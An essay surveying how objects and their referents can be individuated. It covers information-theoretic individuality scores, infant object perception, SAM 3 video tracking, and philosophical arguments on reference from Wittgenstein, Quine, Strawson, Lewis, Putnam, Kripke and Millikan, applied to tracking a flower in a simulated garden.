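Krakauer and colleagues studied a similar pair of units and found that the result depends heavily on the kind of environment. When the environment has memory, a unit that mostly copies it gets a high organismal score. A weathervane in a steady wind would therefore look like an individual by that score, though its colonial score would be low.

Finding an object this way means trying different divisions. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding variables to the system one by one and stopping when the score no longer improves. In an earlier version of the work, *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) thought that adding a second animal's limbs was unlikely to improve the score.

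But the formula scores the enlarged system, so the score includes how well the new limbs predict their own future. A paving stone would add to the score in the same way. If a flower carries 1,020 lasting bits and the stone next to it carries 500, the two together score 1,520, so the procedure adds the stone and then every other stone in the garden. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their organismal and colonial scores never fall as the system grows. They say precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, which they leave for others to supply.

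*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the organismal score for group size and applied it to a simulated ecosystem of evolving species. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. Close to the mutation rate at which no stable population survives, single species scored highest. So the score can have a peak once it is corrected for size. These results are averages over thousands of groups, though, so they show a typical group size but don't identify the boundary of any particular group.

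Turnover is a more basic problem because Krakauer's candidates are fixed sets of variables, as Doubrovinski (2026) points out in *Individuality from information and intervention*. In the garden example, this means defining a flower as a fixed list of molecules or a fixed region of space, two of the crude definitions that Wentworth rejected.

Doubrovinski's alternative uses a window that can move and change shape. To test whether a later window continues an earlier one, we replace the earlier window's contents, run the system forward, and check whether we can tell from the later window what we put in. This must work for at least three-quarters of all possible replacements, and a short program must be able to locate the later window. The test can distinguish two perfect copies of an object, such as two daisies with identical cells, because altering one copy changes its own future but not the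 other's. Comparing the contents of the two copies could not distinguish them.

The theorems concern a much simpler world, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are on. In this grid, a square patch splits into four separate individuals. But every patch of the same shape does this equally well, so the method gives no reason to prefer one as an object. Doubrovinski lists as an open problem a world with self-repairing membranes, which would be more like a plant. The paper states that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction, so the proofs need an independent check.

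### How infants find objects

Infants can pick out objects before they know what kinds of object there are. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, argues that this makes them especially good subjects, because adults' recognition of familiar kinds obscures how they divide up a scene. Spelke proposes four principles: objects hold together as they move (cohesion), stay distinct from one another (boundedness), keep their shape (rigidity), and affect one another only by touching (no action at a distance). Later work also stresses continuity, the principle that an object moves along an unbroken path.

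Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a whole. The infants watched a rod whose middle was behind a box while its visible ends moved from side to side together. Once they lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap where the box had been. They looked longer at the two pieces, and since infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, this suggests they had taken the partly hidden rod to be one piece. Smith (2003) cites a later experiment by Eizenman and Bertenthal with the same result. This result counts against Jean Piaget's view that infants come to perceive whole objects only by acting on things over their first two years.

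According to Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989), the infants they studied relied on motion, perceiving one object when the visible surfaces moved rigidly together and separate objects when the surfaces moved relative to each other. Motion can also help distinguish objects that look alike. In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds objects moving behind two narrow screens, either continuously or with a break in the path, then compared how long the infants looked at one object and at two. Van de Walle (1998) cites this study as part of the evidence that infants expect objects to travel on connected paths.

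The principles have some obvious gaps as a method for finding objects in the garden. They apply to visible surfaces, so the code would first have to find the surfaces in a cloud of molecules. *Object perception and object directed reaching in infancy* suggests that infants may take two touching objects for one, and a flower always touches its stem. A flower that opens also breaks the rule about rigidity, if we apply it strictly. Van de Walle found that infants extend their expectations about objects to shadows, which are not bodies. The experiments are good evidence about how people begin to divide up a scene, but they don't provide a program that returns an object's edge.

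### Clicking on an object in a video

Following a marked object is already routine in computer vision. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that can select one object from a click, box or outline. Given a short phrase such as "yellow daisy", the model selects every matching object in a clip of up to 30 seconds and gives each an identity that should last from frame to frame.

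On each frame, a detector finds everything that matches the phrase, while a tracker predicts where the objects from the previous frame have gone. The program then matches the two sets of outlines by how much they overlap. The tracker keeps a memory of how each object looked in earlier frames, storing only frames in which the object was detected with high confidence. Because a prompt can be ambiguous, the tracker also proposes three outlines for each object and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

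SAM 3 scored 48.8 on LVIS, a test that uses photographs of many kinds of object, where the previous best was 38.5. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects and outlines them more accurately. Carion and colleagues also report that SAM 3 is roughly twice as accurate as earlier systems at finding everything that matches a phrase, in both images and videos. But LVIS tests recognition in still pictures, so the score doesn't measure how often the model keeps track of the right individual.

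Look-alikes and objects that pass out of sight are known causes of failure. To limit these failures, the program regularly replaces the tracker's outline with a confident one from the detector and drops objects that the detector keeps failing to confirm. This helps with a daisy that disappears briefly behind a leaf. But the detector ignores identity by design, so if a gardener swaps two daisies while they are out of view, the model can use only their looks and last positions, which make the wrong flower the likelier match.

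The clips are also much shorter than a flower's life. Those in the training set average about 14 seconds (84 frames at six frames a second). The people who label the test data sometimes disagree about an object's extent, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. Carion and colleagues had three experts label it and allowed more than one right answer, so people still decide where an object ends.

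### The methods in the garden

| Method | Movement | Replaced matter | Look-alikes | Output | What has been run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic blankets (Beck and Ramstead) | Yes | Yes, in the fuse | Doubtful, as a label can jump between balls | A label for every element | Four small simulations |
| Self-prediction (Krakauer and colleagues) | No | No | Only if each has its own variables | A score for each grouping | A two-unit example and simulated ecosystems |
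| Moving windows (Doubrovinski) | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes, by intervention | Regions of a grid | Calculations on one simple rule |
| Infant principles (Spelke) | Yes | Not considered | By an unbroken path | None, as there is no program | Experiments with infants |
| Promptable video (Carion and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, since it sees only surfaces | Weak after a gap | An outline in each frame | Photographs and short videos |

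SAM 3 could probably supply two of the outputs that the garden task requires, the bounding box and the cut-out picture, from rendered images of the simulation, at least over short periods. Only the blanket program produces anything like the required list of particles, but it was tested on hundreds of elements, and a flower has more than 10²² particles. It also can't accept a click, as SAM 3 can, so the user would have to run it on the whole garden and then pick the object that best fits the drawing at time zero.

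All three mathematical methods need some preference for small or simple answers before they can draw an edge. Wentworth's boundary needed one too, so he added a penalty for complexity. Krakauer and colleagues need a penalty for size, Doubrovinski requires windows that a short program can find, and Beck and Ramstead choose the most compact description, a preference that comes with their statistical method. Beck and Ramstead still set the number of possible objects and large-scale variables separately for different tests, allowing eleven objects for the cell and one for the flame. A garden would need settings too, and nobody has shown how to choose them without already knowing roughly which objects are there.

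## Why pointing and describing leave the referent open

Someone who clicks on a petal in a video may want SAM 3 to follow the petal, the flower or the whole plant. People usually resolve such ambiguities without noticing them, but philosophers have argued that some remain no matter how carefully a speaker points or describes. A pointer may leave open what kind of thing its referent is, which of several identical copies it is, or exactly where the referent ends. The most extreme argument is that one could reassign the referents of all the words in a language at once without making any true sentence false.

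### What kind of thing a gesture picks out

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) discusses ostensive definition, or explaining a word by pointing to an example. Someone points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein considers this definition perfectly exact, but a learner who doesn't know that "two" is a number may take it as a name for that group of nuts. If the speaker wanted to name the group, the learner might take the name for a number. A listener could even mistake a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that "an ostensive definition can be variously interpreted in every case".

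The speaker can often prevent the mistake by saying "This number is called 'two'". But then the learner must already understand "number", or the speaker has to explain that word too. Wittgenstein compares this with chess, where someone who is told "This is the king" learns how to use the piece only if they already know the rules that apply to it.

Wittgenstein argues that a speaker's attention does not by itself settle what a gesture refers to. He asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The finger does much the same thing each time, yet people say that they meant or concentrated on something different, and he asks how they did so. Someone can attend to a colour by covering the outline with a hand, or to a shape by tracing it, but no single action or feeling occurs every time. Even a listener who sees the speaker's eyes follow the edge of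 a disc, and who feels what the speaker feels, can misunderstand "That is called a 'circle'". Whether somebody pointed to the shape depends on what happened before and after, and a listener shows how they took the definition by what they do next, such as what they point to when somebody asks for a circle.

Wittgenstein says that pointing works together with training, and that with different training the same gestures would have led to a quite different understanding. The argument shows that a gesture and the feelings that go with it don't fix a referent by themselves, though the gesture may fix one once it is part of an established practice.

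Wittgenstein also objects to Augustine's account of how children learn to speak, because it treats the child as if it "already had a language, only not this one". The experiments with infants suggest that Augustine's account is partly right. Four-month-olds have no words, but they already seem to treat a moving rod as one body, so part of the preparation that Wittgenstein requires comes before language. This ability would help children take "rose" as a word for a whole flower, but it would not help them understand "two".

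In the garden, the boundary at time zero encloses a rose, but it could also indicate a bud, a shade of red or the number one. If the user meant the bud, the code should stop when the bud opens. Wentworth's instructions exclude the colour and the number by asking for a list of particles, and they exclude the bud by requiring the code to follow the flower as it blooms. These instructions, which are in the English description of the task rather than in the boundary, play the same role as the word "number" in the example with the nuts.

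### Flowers, flower parts and flower stages

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that even a good deal of further conversation would leave one ambiguity in place. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, and there is a momentary stage of a rabbit, which is the rabbit as it exists at one instant. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these. In the same way, nobody can point to a rose without also pointing to an undetached part of a rose and to a momentary stage of one. (A fallen petal does not count, because it is no longer attached.)

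The linguist could point to one petal, then to another, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" favours whole flowers only if the local expression the linguist translates as "the same" does mean that. It might instead mean "belongs together with", in which case "yes" is also the right answer about two parts of one flower. The words for plurals and numbers raise the same difficulty. Quine argued that a translator can compensate for an odd translation of "gavagai" by changing the translations of these other words, so that the odd translation and the ordinary one both fit everything the speakers would agree or disagree with.

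Quine generalised this as *ontological relativity*, the thesis that it makes no sense to say absolutely which objects a theory is about. One can only say how to interpret the theory in a background theory, and the answer depends on both the background theory and the manual chosen for translating the original theory into it. Saying which objects the background theory is about requires a further background theory. In practice, people stop this regress by taking their own language at face value, so an English speaker can still say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

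Quine thought there was no fact, even a hidden one, about whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts, because he held that meaning includes nothing beyond what observable behaviour can reveal. Someone who rejects this premise can accept the whole story about the linguist and still think that "gavagai" refers to rabbits and not to their parts.

Others have doubted that the rival translations fit what people say. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, reviews objections by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor that also apply to flowers. Suppose that "rose" applies to undetached rose parts, and consider a red rose with one white petal. If "white" applies to all white things, the petal is both white and a rose part, so "there is a white rose here" is true, though it should be false. If "white" applies only to parts of white roses, the sentence is false, but we can no longer call a fence white.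 If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, we can call a fence white, but the petal is itself a white thing, so its parts are white rose parts and the sentence is true again.

Fodor's objection uses a word for a thing and a word for one of its parts, such as "rabbit" and "ear". The odd translation takes these to mean "undetached part of a rabbit" and "undetached part of an ear". A rabbit's ear is an undetached part of a rabbit, and presumably also counts as an undetached part of an ear. The translation therefore seems to make "something is both a rabbit and an ear" true, although nothing is both.

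Quine never worked out the rival interpretations in detail, so Williams does this for a fragment of English. In the version with stages, "rabbit" applies to momentary stages, and a *temporal counterpart* relation links the stages of one rabbit. "This rabbit was running" is true if the present stage has an earlier counterpart that was running. This is an ordinary way to treat the past tense, which Evans doubted an interpretation using stages could handle. Williams also replies that speakers could avoid counting each stage as a separate rabbit by using the counterpart relation instead of strict identity. A hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday holds infinitely many stages, but they are all counterparts of one another, so they count as one rabbit.

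Some sentences require an addition to the theory. What John was doing at any one instant can't make "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" true, since he might have read only the last page. Williams therefore lets predicates such as "reads *War and Peace*" apply to a stage relative to a period of time, while "is a rabbit" needs no such addition.

To handle undetached parts, Williams applies the same method to space. "Rabbit" applies to the smallest parts of rabbits, and a positional counterpart relation links the parts of one rabbit. A tiny part of our rose could then be "red here and white there", because it has red counterparts in most petals and white ones in another. Fodor's objection looks harder to answer here, since a tiny part of a petal is also a tiny part of a flower. One might make "petal" and "flower" apply relative to regions of different sizes, as the stage theory does with periods,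 but anyone who specifies those regions must know where the whole flower ends.

The counterpart relations raise a similar doubt about both rivals. Two parts are counterparts when they belong to the same flower, so anyone who can apply the relation can apparently pick out whole flowers already. Evans argued that a theory of meaning should be simple, and that words should apply to things whose boundaries speakers are sensitive to. Gardeners notice where a rose ends, but rarely where an arbitrary part of it does. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary translation. Quine could reply that a simpler translation is more convenient, but that this doesn't make it the only correct one.

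So the gavagai argument makes it plausible that pointing, together with every "yes" and "no", doesn't settle whether a word refers to flowers or flower stages. The case for parts is weaker. Williams's theories cover only part of English and assume that the past and the future are as real as the present, which some philosophers deny. Even if they covered the whole language, we would still need Quine's premise about behaviour to conclude that nothing else could settle the matter.

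The difference would hardly affect the garden code. At any moment, a flower, its momentary stage and the collection of all its undetached parts contain the same particles, so the code would return the same list for all of them. Only the answer to a question such as "How many things have you followed?" would depend on which one was meant.

### Which of two identical gardens

Unlike a gesture, a description in general terms doesn't even guarantee that the referent is nearby. P. F. Strawson, in *Individuals* (1959), considered the possibility that some distant region of the universe exactly duplicates ours. That region would contain a garden with an identical gate, rose and gardener, so "the red rose by the gate" would be true of both roses. Even a description of how every molecule is arranged wouldn't distinguish them, because the two gardens would share every general detail. Strawson's argument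 doesn't require that such a region exists, only that a description in general terms cannot rule it out.

Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, explains that Strawson's solution is to link the description to something the speaker can identify demonstratively, for example by pointing at it. "The rose by this gate" fits only one rose, since the duplicate is by another gate. The same method works for things nobody can see. Astronomers could at first describe Neptune only as the planet disturbing Uranus, but they could point to Uranus. Strawson suggests that all reference to absent things may depend on some demonstrative in this way.

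Bayne asks whether every particular thing out of sight has such a link to something the speaker can point to. Strawson thought that everything in space and time does, because reference starts from the speaker's own place in space and time, and everything else lies at some distance and in some direction from there.

Gestures and descriptions therefore complement each other. A speaker who explains a word by pointing at two nuts shows which things they have in mind, but not whether the word is a number. The description "the red rose by the gate" gives the kind of thing, but it fits every identical copy equally well. "This rose", said while pointing, identifies both the kind and the particular object. The garden code gets its standpoint from the coordinates of the user's boundary, which someone measured from a particular corner of the simulation. If the simulation contained two identical gardens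 and the code had only a description, it would have to return both roses.

John Perry's examples show that more description can't replace a speaker's standpoint. In "Frege on Demonstratives" (1977), an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library at Stanford. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however much he learns from them, he still doesn't know that *he* is Lingens or that *this* is the aisle he has read about. In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and dealt with the sack in his own cart only when he realised "I am making a mess".

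"I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, words whose referent depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry used his examples mainly to explain belief and action, but they also apply to the duplicate gardens. Both gardeners think "I'll water this rose", and each refers to the rose in front of her. Strawson's argument thus shows that general descriptions cannot guarantee a single referent, but it gives no reason to think that either gardener's reference is uncertain.

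The essayist Jessica Taylor has drawn a stronger conclusion about the world itself. She argued that reference requires indexicals. Critics objected that this was a fact about agents who refer to things, and that the world might still contain things nobody can refer to. Taylor replied that the phrase "things that nobody can refer to" already refers to them, so anyone who asserts that they exist contradicts themselves.

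Taylor accepts that people may lack a concept for something. Nobody in the Middle Ages had a concept of caesium, but somebody could have referred to it vaguely as one of the things people would know about 500 years later. A speaker can also consistently say that *another* agent can't refer to something, because the speaker can refer to it. Taylor rejects only the claim that there are things even the speaker can't refer to.

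One objection is that a phrase can refer to a class without singling out any of its members. A commenter gave the real numbers as an example. We could in principle list all possible names, but no list can contain all the real numbers, so some real numbers have no name. Another commenter pointed out that this is harder to state precisely than it looks, since standard set theory can't define which numbers are definable in standard set theory. Taylor added that the original argument concerned single things, such as "the objective world", and that a reference to a class must also have some relation to the speaker's observations or actions.

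The critics still seem to be right. Taylor's argument shows that nobody can give an example of something beyond all reference, but it doesn't show that no such thing exists. Similarly, there are surely many pebbles that no one has ever mentioned, even though nobody can pick one up and truthfully say "no one has ever mentioned this one".

### Which molecules belong to the flower

Suppose we have settled what kind of thing the gardener is referring to and which copy of it, and the answer is this rose. She may still not have referred to any exact collection of molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* introduces this difficulty with a cloud. From the ground the cloud may seem to have a sharp edge, but up close thousands of droplets are neither definitely part of it nor definitely outside it. The core together with any selection of these droplets looks and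 behaves like a cloud.

If just 20 molecules may or may not be part of a flower, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, collections that contain all of its definite molecules and some, all or none of the doubtful ones. Each collection seems to qualify as the flower equally well. We therefore appear to have more than a million flowers, or none, or one that we chose arbitrarily. The "flower minus one cell" that Wentworth accepted as an object raises the same problem with cells.

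This puzzle comes from Unger (1980), in *The problem of the many*, and P. T. Geach published a similar one the same year. Unger used plausible assumptions about boundaries to argue that wherever there seems to be one cat, there are really many millions (Jones 2010, *Too Many Cats*). David Lewis changed the puzzle slightly by treating it as a matter of vagueness, meaning that people have never decided exactly which molecules the word "cat" covers.

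*Many, but almost one* (2025), an online summary of Lewis's 1993 paper of the same title, sets out the paper's two answers to the puzzle. One is *supervaluationism*, on which we count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Each precise version of "flower" selects one collection of molecules, so "there is exactly one flower inside the boundary" is true. "This molecule is part of the flower" is neither true nor false if the molecule is one of the 20. Oddly, it is true that some exact collection of molecules is the flower, but not true of any particular collection that it is the flower.

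The other answer is that the candidates are *almost identical*. Any two of them differ by at most 20 molecules out of an enormous number. If we count things that overlap this much as one thing, the million candidates make one flower. This lets Lewis say something that sounds absurd, which is that all of the candidates are flowers. Williams (2005), in *An Argument for the Many*, uses Mount Kilimanjaro, where Lewis would say that billions of overlapping candidates are all mountains. Williams argues that supervaluationists should agree. Otherwise they lose their best explanation of why people find the sorites argument tempting. (In one version, removing a single molecule never destroys a mountain, so we could remove them all and still have a mountain.)

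In *Many Many Problems*, Weatherson (2003) lists four published objections to the supervaluationist answer. Stephen Schiffer's objection concerns reports of speech. If Ann says that the rose is dying, a report that she said so is true. But she did not say anything about an exact collection of molecules, so the report seems false on every precise version of "the rose". Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin raise a similar problem about beliefs, though they see it as a reason for more research rather than for giving up the theory. Roy Sorensen argues that supervaluationism conflicts with the view that names refer directly to their bearers.

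Neil McKinnon objects that there is no plausible account of which precise versions are acceptable. A version of the flower that leaves out one surface molecule is surely acceptable, while one that leaves out half a petal is not. An account has to set a limit somewhere between them, and that limit looks as vague as the edge of the flower. McKinnon (2002), in *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, thinks the same considerations count against the epistemic theory of vagueness, which holds that there is one exact edge but we can't tell where it is. Wentworth's reply about the doubtful cell is close to this theory.

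The problem of the many shows that an ordinary use of "this flower" doesn't select one exact collection of molecules, but the flower's extent may still be mostly settled. If only the outermost layer of molecules is doubtful on a petal a fifth of a millimetre thick, then about three molecules in a million are doubtful, and the rest are definitely in or out. The join between flower and stem is probably a much larger source of doubt.

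The garden code could use Lewis's approach and return two lists, one of the molecules that every acceptable boundary includes and one of those that only some include. This would meet Wentworth's standard for ambiguous cases. But to write the code, someone would have to answer McKinnon's question about which boundaries are acceptable.

### Reassigning every word at once

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument starts from the fact that we can systematically exchange the referents of words without changing whether any sentence is true or false, provided the exchange is thorough enough.

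In a hypothetical garden with a rose, a tulip and a bee, the bee visits the rose and there are no other visits. We can map the rose to the tulip, the tulip to the bee and the bee to the rose, then reinterpret every name and predicate according to this mapping.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the rose" | the rose | the tulip |
| "the tulip" | the tulip | the bee |
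| "the bee" | the bee | the rose |
| "is a flower" | the rose and the tulip | the tulip and the bee |
| "has wings" | the bee | the rose |
| "visits" | the bee to the rose | the rose to the tulip |

"The bee visits the rose" is now about the rose and the tulip, in that order, and it is still true because "visits" now applies to that pair. "The tulip has wings" is now about the bee, but it is still false because "has wings" now applies only to the rose. "No flower has wings" is still true because "flower" now applies to the tulip and the bee.

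The example works for a general reason. Let I be the usual interpretation, and let π be a rule that sends every object to exactly one object, never sends two objects to the same one, and leaves no object out. The shifted interpretation J assigns

J(a) = π(I(a)) to each name a

J(R) = all the sequences (π(d₁), …, π(dₙ)) for which (d₁, …, dₙ) is in I(R), to each predicate R

A simple sentence is true when the objects it names stand in the relation it expresses. J applies π to both the objects and the relation, and because π never merges two objects, the new objects stand in the new relation exactly when the old ones stood in the old one. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "some" or "every" also keep theirs, because π leaves no object out and an object fits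 a description on I exactly when its counterpart under π fits it on J. There are six such rules for three objects, including the one that changes nothing, and 3,628,800 for ten.

Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates the argument with a small model of three words and five objects, using sentences such as "Nana is a cat". Quine's related device replaces each object with everything in the universe except that object. "The rose" would then refer to the universe minus the rose, and "is red" would apply to the universe minus any red thing, so "The rose is red" would still be true.

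Checking sentences against experience doesn't settle what their words refer to. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always discusses "operational" and "theoretical" constraints before presenting the argument. Theoretical constraints require certain sentences, such as the laws of an accepted theory, to be true. Azzouni thinks they do little by themselves to fix reference. Operational constraints connect sentences with observation, so that people accept "the bee is on the rose" when they have the right experiences. But these constraints also apply to whole sentences, and the shift satisfies them too because it doesn't change any sentence's truth value.

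Meaning might instead depend on what would be true in other circumstances. Putnam's example in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) allows for this by reinterpreting "cat" and "mat" according to three cases. If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, both words keep their usual meaning. If no cat is on any mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same possible circumstances as before. Putnam points out that someone who grew up with these odd meanings would need equally contrived definitions to state ours.

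According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam used the result as a *reductio*, an argument that rejects a view by deriving something unacceptable from it. He did not conclude that "cat" might really refer to cherries. His target was metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and that sentences are true when they correspond to it. If objects exist independently of language, something has to connect each word with the right ones, and Putnam argued that a realist can't say what does. Speakers who stay within their own language can still say that "rose" refers to roses. They also need that language to describe the shift, because anyone who states a scheme in which "the rose" refers to the tulip has to use the word "tulip" in its usual sense.

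The permutation result is a theorem, at least for languages with the simple grammar of formal logic. It shows that the truth values of all the sentences in such a language don't determine what its words refer to. To conclude that nothing does, one must also assume that reference depends only on the truth of whole sentences. Lewis rejects this assumption in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) and holds that some candidate referents are more eligible than others because they are more natural.

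Many philosophers would instead deny it because the word "rose" has a causal connection with roses that it doesn't have with tulips. Williams observes that anyone who thinks "London" might refer to the star Betelgeuse must either deny that causes help fix reference or treat talk about causes as "just more theory", open to reinterpretation like everything else. But causes help much less with the gavagai argument. Light from the rose also comes from its momentary stages and undetached parts, so a causal connection that excludes the tulip does not exclude these. It is also unlikely to decide between two collections of molecules that differ only at the edge of a petal.

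## Causal history and function as what fixes a referent

Swapping the referents of "rose" and "tulip" throughout a language can leave every true sentence true, but it doesn't change which flower a gardener was looking at when she named it. According to causal theories of reference, such facts determine what words refer to. According to functional theories, reference also depends on what a word or brain state is for, which is determined by what its past usefulness depended on. Neither kind of theory requires the speaker to have an accurate description of the referent, so both are relevant to whether a language model that has only processed text can refer to a rose.

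### Names and their histories

John Searle thought that the meaning of a name is a loose cluster of descriptions. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, gives the example of Aristotle, whom one speaker may know as Alexander's teacher and another as the most famous philosopher from Stagira. Both speakers refer to Aristotle because both descriptions belong to the cluster.

Saul Kripke attacked views of this kind in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, although the belief is false. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator still refers to Cicero, although the description fits many other people. Kripke proposed that a name starts with a kind of baptism and is then passed from person to person, each intending to refer to the same thing as the person they heard it from. The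 name refers to whoever or whatever was baptized, even if the speaker has forgotten where they heard it. Kripke called this a picture rather than a theory because he gave no necessary and sufficient conditions for a name to refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a similar case. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. But if Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His reference to Peano also doesn't depend on his believing that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", a description that does fit the right man. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that both mathematicians went by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and got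 their present names later. The description then doesn't fit Peano, but Luke still refers to him.

A chain doesn't always preserve the referent. Kripke himself mentioned "Santa Claus", which goes back to a real saint but now stands for a fictional character. Gareth Evans (1973) added "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied it to the island by mistake, while intending to follow local use. Michael Devitt suggested that a name has many points of contact with its bearer, not just the baptism, so centuries of sailors using "Madagascar" for the island can outweigh its origin. This handles the example, but we need a way to weigh the contacts, and nobody can say exactly when the name changed its referent.

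Hilary Putnam extended the causal account to kinds in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows any chemistry, speakers on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people there have been drinking and talking about. The same applies to individuals, since the two gardeners in Strawson's duplicate gardens refer to different roses even though their descriptions are identical.

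Putnam also argued that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is still false, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that botanists would call beeches.

### What the gardener was in contact with

Suppose the gardener looks at a rose and says, "I'll call this one Ruby." The light that reached her came from the flower, but also from a few of its petals, from their surfaces and from the flower as it existed at that instant. The causal chain also goes back beyond the flower, to the sun and to whoever planted it. If she is naming a kind instead of an individual, the candidates include the flower's species, roses, flowering plants and living things. Her causal contact with the flower doesn't by itself determine which of these she is naming. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, in *Language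 and Reality* (1987), call this the *qua problem*, because she has to name the object *qua* flower, or as a flower.

Later events rule out some candidate referents. If a petal falls and the gardener goes on calling what remains "Ruby", she was not naming that petal. If she uses the name again the next day, she was not naming only the flower at that one instant. But such events don't rule out the undetached parts and linked stages from Quine's gavagai argument, because later contact with the flower is also contact with them.

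Devitt and Sterelny conclude that a namer also needs some general category in mind, such as "plant" or "physical object". The right category is hard to choose. If it is "plant" and Ruby turns out to be made of silk, it follows that the gardener named nothing, but she plainly did name something. "Physical object" covers a silk rose, but it also covers each petal, so it doesn't settle whether she named the whole flower or one of its petals.

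We also have to explain how the word or thought "plant" gets its referent. If another description fixes it, we need an account of the words in that description, and if causal contact fixes it, the qua problem returns. The regress could end in an ability that doesn't depend on language, such as the ability of four-month-olds to treat a moving rod as one body. But we would still have to explain what makes the infant's state about the whole rod, and under a causal theory we could appeal only to the light that reaches the infant from the rod's two visible ends.

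### Putnam's rejoinder

Putnam thought that causes couldn't defeat the permutation argument, because a causal theory is "just more theory". Suppose Ann looks at the rose and says "rose", and a causal theorist adds the sentence "the rose caused Ann's remark" to our account of the garden. The permutation in the earlier example sent the rose to the tulip, and we can extend it to map Ann's remark to itself. "Caused" usually applies to the rose and the remark, so on the shifted interpretation it applies to the tulip and the remark. The new sentence is still true, but it is now about the tulip, and any further sentences about causes could be reinterpreted in the same way.

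The best answer is that a causal theory of reference, if true, applies even to speakers who have never heard of it. Their words refer to things because those things caused their use of the words, whether or not anyone accepts a sentence saying so. David Lewis made this point in *Putnam's Paradox*, where he wrote that a correct interpretation has to satisfy the causal constraint itself, not merely make a *statement* of the constraint true. The tulip did not cause Ann's remark, so the shifted interpretation breaks the constraint even though it makes the statement true.

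Luke's case has the same structure. He believes that his use of "Peano" goes back to the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this belief is wrong, but that the actual history of his use still makes Peano the referent.

Putnam could still ask why this causal relation, rather than some other relation between words and things, should count as reference. A causal theorist can answer that this relation explains what people do. Someone who orders a rose from a nursery usually receives a rose, partly because of the nursery's past dealings with roses. This shows that causes could fix reference, but not that they are enough. The qua problem in particular remains, because the petals and their surfaces also helped cause Ann's remark.

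### From causes to functions

A theory based only on causes also has trouble accounting for mistakes. If silk roses and living ones both make the gardener think "rose", the theory seems to imply that her thought is about living-or-silk roses, so she would never be wrong when she waters a silk one.

Functional theories add a standard of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the heart to explain the usual account of function. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why hearts still exist. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, even if no one observes it.

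Ruth Millikan applied this idea to meaning in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her view, an inner state is about the condition that had to hold for the rest of the organism to use that state successfully. The relevant uses are the past ones that explain why organisms still have the state. That explanation can involve learning within one lifetime as well as evolution. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When people look at Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which they see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, these neurons fire without an edge and so misrepresent the scene.

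The referent need not be the usual cause. Rustling leaves may cause nine out of ten activations of a nervous animal's predator detector. The detector still refers to predators, because evolution preserved it for the times when it detected one. Explaining such cases is a clear advantage of a theory based on function over one based on correlation.

### The frog and the fly

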